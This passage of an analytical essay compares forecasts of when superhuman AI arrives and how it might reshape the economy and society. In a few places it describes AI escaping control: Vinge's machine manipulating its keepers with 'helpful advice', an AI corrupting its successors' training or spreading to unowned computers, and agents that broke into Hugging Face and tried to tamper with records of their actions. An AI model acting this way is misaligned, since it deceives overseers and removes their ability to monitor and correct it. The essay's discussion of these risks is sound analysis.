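Differences between the milestones explain some of the gap, but less than one might expect. An AI researcher is narrower than a machine that can do everything, and AI Impacts' definition includes physical work. But the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI to be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, while the Forecasting Research Institute's requires it only to exceed the 90th percentile at most non-physical work. The institute's expert panel still gives a date more than twenty years later for a target that is easier in most respects, although the target's limits on cost and need for agreement might add a few years.

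Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, though they urge companies to slow it down. If companies did so, 2027 would pass without a superhuman AI researcher, but that would not make the forecast wrong. A panellist who expects wars, regulation or a collapse in investment might reasonably give a later date while agreeing with Lifland and colleagues about what is technically possible.

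The surveys also predate the METR report. This seriously weakens AI Impacts' figure, which was 21 months old when the report appeared. The timing explains little of the gap with the expert panel, because Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was already mid-2028 in April 2026, the month the panel's survey began. Lifland said the report moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Even if the panellists moved their dates as far as he did, most of the gap would remain.

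Selection biases these forecasts in both directions. Portfolio reports that only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and that the survey probably underrepresents leading AI companies because they now publish less. But people who already think AI is close are more likely to join an organisation that forecasts it. Similarly, in the older collection of predictions, people working on general AI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers.

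The remaining disagreement is mostly about which evidence to trust. Someone who has seen models improve inside a company, or who trusts METR's account of data that outsiders can't see, has a reason to extend the recent trend. Someone without that evidence may give more weight to how rarely technologies have changed the world within a few years, and to the long record of AI forecasts that missed their dates. Both approaches are defensible, but they give very different answers once forecasters account for acceleration.

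Suppose three people agree at the start of 2027 that superintelligence requires twenty more years of progress at the old pace. The first expects that pace to continue and says 2047. The second thinks progress is now twice as fast and will stay that way, so she says 2037. The third expects the pace to keep doubling every year, with two years' worth of progress in 2027, four in 2028 and eight in 2029. The remaining six would take less than five months, so his date is 2030. Their dates span seventeen years because they expect different rates of progress.

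### How the forecasts have scored so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their specific predictions about 2025 from *AI 2027* and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that pace, something the scenario placed twenty months after publication would take about 31 months. They later raised the estimate to 75 per cent, and in August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent. On the August range, the superhuman coder that the scenario predicted for March 2027 would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028.

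In the scenario, a model scored 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at almost exactly the pace predicted by the forecasters' model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

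Like Kurzweil, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they graded more strictly and published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results. In February they judged that AI's contribution to research was behind schedule. By November they thought it was five months ahead. Some of that reversal must be due to the difficulty of measuring that contribution.

The expert panel, by contrast, has underestimated progress on the one question that events have nearly settled. Asked for the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The experts also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, but if the length doubled every four months,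 it would pass eight hours in about October 2026.

One benchmark is a small sample, and forecasters who expect human-level AI soon have not generally been more accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected it by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Someone can also predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong by decades about what follows from them. The forecasts for 2027 should separate the groups better, although the main milestone depends on which researchers a company *would* choose, which the company may not disclose.

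## How would society change?

Nearly everyone who expects superintelligence also expects it to transform society, but they disagree about how. People might die out, retire, become partly machine, or stay much as they are but have to make a century's worth of decisions in ten years. Each forecast depends heavily on who the writer thinks would control the machines and who would own them.

### Successors, partners or tools

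Vinge opened *The Coming Technological Singularity* by predicting that the human era would end shortly after the first superhuman intelligence appeared. He expected superhuman minds to take over invention, and developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen within a century. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he compared the event to the rise of humans among the animals and said everything beyond it was completely unknowable.

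Vinge didn't think people could keep control. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have nearly two years to plan for each minute they spent thinking, and he expected it to offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Its makers could build strict rules into its mind, but he thought the rules would make it less capable, so competitors would build machines without them. In his worst case, people would die out, or live among superhuman minds as animals now live among people. In his best case, people would become superhuman themselves, and those who preferred not to change would be treated kindly and perhaps given the illusion of being in charge. Vinge wrote almost nothing about ownership, presumably because owning a machine means little if you can't control it.

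Moravec expected much the same succession but welcomed it, and called the machines humanity's "mind children". His 1999 book *Robot* describes the stage before it. Automated companies would undercut those that employed people until almost nobody had a job. People would still be able to vote, and would vote to tax the companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. Laws would keep the companies obedient on Earth, but machines that left for space would be beyond those laws and would evolve as they competed with one another. Some people would transfer their minds into machines and join them. The pension is the weak point of this forecast, because the powerful companies that voters have often taxed needed workers and customers, and Moravec's would need neither.

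In Kurzweil's forecast, people avoid the conflict by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near*, microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels connect neurons to computers outside the body. The artificial part of a person's thinking then grows exponentially while the biological part stays the same, so the artificial part soon does most of the thinking. People would have no reason to fear superior machines, since they would have become such machines themselves. Kurzweil expected almost everyone to be able to afford this, as happened with mobile phones. But a person whose thoughts ran partly on a company's computers would depend heavily on that company. A pure AI would also have no biological part to slow it down, so merged people might come to add little, as human partners of chess programs did.

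William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assume that people will still make the important decisions, at least at first, and worry that they will have too little time. If the century after 1925 had passed ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, wrote that he and the others involved would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Such a speedup would be like technology developing at its usual pace while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

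MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open who would hold power and who would own the wealth. An AI or a small group of people might take over. With loyal machines, a dictator would no longer need soldiers and officials, who can desert. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it. Small differences in growth could also shift power between countries. If the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's.

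### How fast is a century in a decade?

MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify their prediction. They assume that research effort normally grows by 4 per cent a year and that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) then grows by 1.25 per cent a year. Over a century, this multiplies productivity by about 3.5. For the same increase to happen in ten years, productivity would have to grow by about 13 per cent a year.

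They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Their cautious scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. Under the formula, productivity would then rise fiftyfold, equivalent to more than three hundred years of ordinary progress.

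The formula leaves out laboratories, machines and waiting time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that, with so much thinking available, researchers could choose their experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining limits, they raise the required increase in effort from 600-fold to 10,000-fold, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is still more likely than not. But in a footnote they test a stricter assumption, that most research steps have to wait for earlier ones. The ten-million-fold increase then gives growth of about 20 per cent a year, compared with a target of 15 per cent in that version. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this calculation ignores that ideas get harder to find.

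Robots could remove some of the physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year. It would earn $225,000 a year after running costs of $25,000, so it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could use the earnings to buy more robots. This assumes that a robot does as much in an hour as a person, which no general-purpose robot does today. It also assumes that the price of the work does not fall as robots multiply, but it soon would.

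### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson predicts far faster growth without modelling research. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. Each of his growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

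His other estimates differ a good deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 mailing-list message, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In a 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quotes, he said that if the next transition resembled the last two, growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and a doubling would take between a week and a month instead of fifteen years. These figures don't match, because a speedup of that size would cut fifteen years to between about three weeks and three months.

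| | Output after one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy today | 1.035 times | 20 years |
| A century of progress in a decade (productivity only) | 1.13 times | 5.6 years |
| A common threshold for "explosive growth" | 1.3 times | 2.6 years |
| Hanson, 60 times faster | 16 times | 3 months |
| Hanson, 250 times faster | About 100,000 times | 3 weeks |

Two past transitions are very little evidence for predicting a third, and Stone Age world output can only be estimated because nobody measured it at the time. Open Philanthropy notes that Hanson relied mainly on figures compiled by the economist Brad De Long. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the modern period could be a new mode or simply the latest part of a continuous acceleration. If it is a mode, the date of the next one can be roughly estimated. Growth of a few hundredfold takes about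 eight doublings, or 120 years at fifteen years each. In 1998 Hanson thought that the industrial mode had lasted about a century, which would put the next one at around 2020, give or take a few decades.

The history does not show what the next mode would be. *Economics Of The Singularity*, the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, proposes machine intelligence at or above the human level. Hanson later explained on Overcoming Bias that the printed version was bolder than his last draft, where he wrote only that such a change "may" come.

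In Hanson's scenario, human labour no longer earns most income, so people prosper only if they own capital. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) quotes him as saying that human incomes could rise rapidly if people kept a constant fraction of capital. Humanity as a whole might grow richer even if that fraction fell. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, people would together be ten times richer. But those who had lived on wages and owned no capital when the growth began would benefit little.

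### What the slowest task does to growth

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the conditions for explosive growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They start from the fact that people want many different things and cannot easily replace one with another. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and now accounts for about 1 per cent of American output. Work that nobody has learned to do faster remains expensive and increasingly determines how fast the economy grows.

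An extreme example makes this clear. Suppose that people always want goods and services in fixed proportions, and that whatever machines can do becomes free. All the workers then move to the remaining tasks, so

output = number of workers / share of tasks that still need people

If machines take over half the tasks, output doubles once and then stops growing. If they take over 5 per cent of the *remaining* tasks every year, output grows by about 5 per cent a year indefinitely, so automation can continue for centuries without growth speeding up.

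If machines do everything, including making more machines, output is proportional to the number of machines. If a dollar's worth of machines produces fifty cents of output a year and their owners reinvest half of it, the economy grows by 25 per cent a year, ignoring wear. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, it grows by 50 per cent. The growth rate can keep rising in this way without output ever becoming infinite. If machines also do the research, output may become infinite at a finite date, provided research does not get harder too quickly.

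MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. That may be true of knowledge, but Aghion, Jones and Jones give a reason to doubt that it is true of the economy. If mathematics advanced greatly and medicine did not, society would spend most of its money on medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in a footnote that average progress does not translate directly into productivity.

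Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* notes that standard models usually predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour very effectively. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this result fails if doubling the machines even slightly less than doubles output, because diminishing returns eventually slow growth. The objection is correct, and limits on land, energy or raw materials might well cause such a shortfall. But the slowdown can take a long time. If output rises with the number of machines to the power 0.95, an economy that starts by growing 30 per cent a year still grows 21 per cent a year after its stock of machines has increased a thousandfold.

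### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a transition in economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in final form in 2021. In his model, the transition depends on whether information technology can replace other inputs or only complement them. If it can replace them, productivity growth should be accelerating, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. People should also be spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest.

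Five of his seven tests came out negative. The two positive tests were for a rising share of income going to capital and a shift within capital towards information technology. He thought that even if those trends continued, they would not produce a singularity before about 2100.

His data come from before the current boom. Data centres have spread since then, which fits one of the tests he had already found positive. The productivity test still looks negative. In 2026 Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that productivity growth had been fairly strong but "nothing really amazing". These are good tests of whether a transformation is under way, but they would give little warning of one that began suddenly, because machines that can do only part of the work may barely affect the figures.

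### What could go wrong, and what might soften it

Chan and colleagues name three ways an intelligence explosion would make AI more dangerous. The first is that threats could arrive faster than society can adapt. In computer security, attackers and defenders might both speed up. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. Models that understand biology might also arrive before reliable ways to stop people misusing them.

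The second is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI with the wrong goals could corrupt the training of its successors or spread to computers its owners do not run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

The third is that checks on power could fail. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A modest military lead might become decisive, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first. Governments that automate their main functions would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

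Chan and colleagues give reasons why the effects might be milder. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time. New technologies would still need experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval. AI could also speed up safety research. If rivals soon got the same systems, no one would stay far ahead for long.

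Some of these factors could also increase the danger. Slow trials and factories would delay new medicines, including a vaccine against an engineered virus. The rapid spread of powerful systems limits the power of any one company or state, but it also puts them in the hands of more people who might misuse them. Slow technological progress would not prevent a loss of control if the AI needed only access to computers.

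### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. An AI company can speed up invention without doing much to speed up changes in how people work. Factories gained little when their owners only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners put a motor on each machine and rearranged the whole building, a change that took industry almost forty years.

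Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. They cite a commercial program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. In their view, people stay in control largely because they adopt AI slowly, and more and more human work consists of directing and checking machines.

AI may spread faster than the electric motor did. Factory owners had to buy motors, rewire buildings and train workers, while a better AI model can reach every customer over the internet on the same day. A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the work of reorganising a business. New companies designed around AI could also replace old ones that refused to change, although the newcomers would still need customers, licences and insurance.

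A more serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI could improve very fast inside one company while the rest of the economy hardly changed. They would then be right about the economy but miss the main danger.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. A machine confined to a data centre might therefore excel at AI research but remain mediocre at diplomacy or running a hospital. The argument seems plausible for skills that depend on how particular people and institutions behave, but less so for programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

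Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory constraints could also substantially slow the use of AI, even after it can improve itself. For example, after Pfizer's Covid vaccine finished its main trial, almost a month passed before American regulators held their advisory meeting, partly because the rules require fifteen days' notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that if industry could double every few years, a single country that waived its rules would soon have most of the world's industry. But they assume the fast growth, and the country would still need imported materials and machines until it could make its own.

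### Output, adoption and jobs in 2026

So far the economy fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture much better than any of the others. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of firms, though adoption of a useful technology often speeds up before it levels off. Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

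The bottleneck is clearest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. AI had made writing code much faster, but not deciding what to build, testing it or finding users.

Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher jobs as the singularity approached, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Smith wrote in 2026 that AI had not significantly disrupted employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen agreed in August that there was no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This could be an early version of what Vinge described, but it could also partly reflect other pressures on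 those occupations, such as overhiring by technology companies a few years earlier. If AI is the cause, its first effect is that companies hire fewer beginners, which shows up much less in total employment than mass redundancies would.

### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

In November 2026 Smith argued on Noahpinion that people were spending too much time on this question. If AI can reach a threshold that triggers an explosion, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which he thinks nobody could arrange. Safety researchers could not keep up with an explosion, so the AI would end up choosing its own goals. If there is no explosion, steady progress at the present rate will still make AI superhuman at most things within relatively few years.

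He is right that a delay is not a solution, but a few years could matter a lot if people used them well, as Amodei claims they could. Smith's arithmetic also accounts only for a slower approach to the threshold. If a limit on the pace of AI development still held afterwards, the explosion itself would take longer, and people would have more time for each decision. It is unclear, though, whether anyone could enforce such a limit at that stage.

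Smith's point about the economy is stronger. He doubts that output would rise smoothly even if AI improved smoothly, because businesses usually adopt a technology only once it is good enough to be worth the cost. Productivity in that line of work then rises quickly for a while and levels off. He cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines, and describes the result as many small, local singularities.

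A hospital might let AI read its scans only once the AI misses fewer tumours than its doctors do. Years of improvement below that threshold would change nothing, and then the hospital would change its practice within a year or two. If AI crosses the thresholds for different kinds of work at widely spaced times, the economy as a whole still grows fairly smoothly, and the modest figures of 2026 could continue for a long time. If it crosses many of them close together, the same figures could come just before a very abrupt change. An intelligence explosion would push AI past many thresholds in a year or two, so whether one happens matters for the economy, although each hospital would still need time to change its practice.
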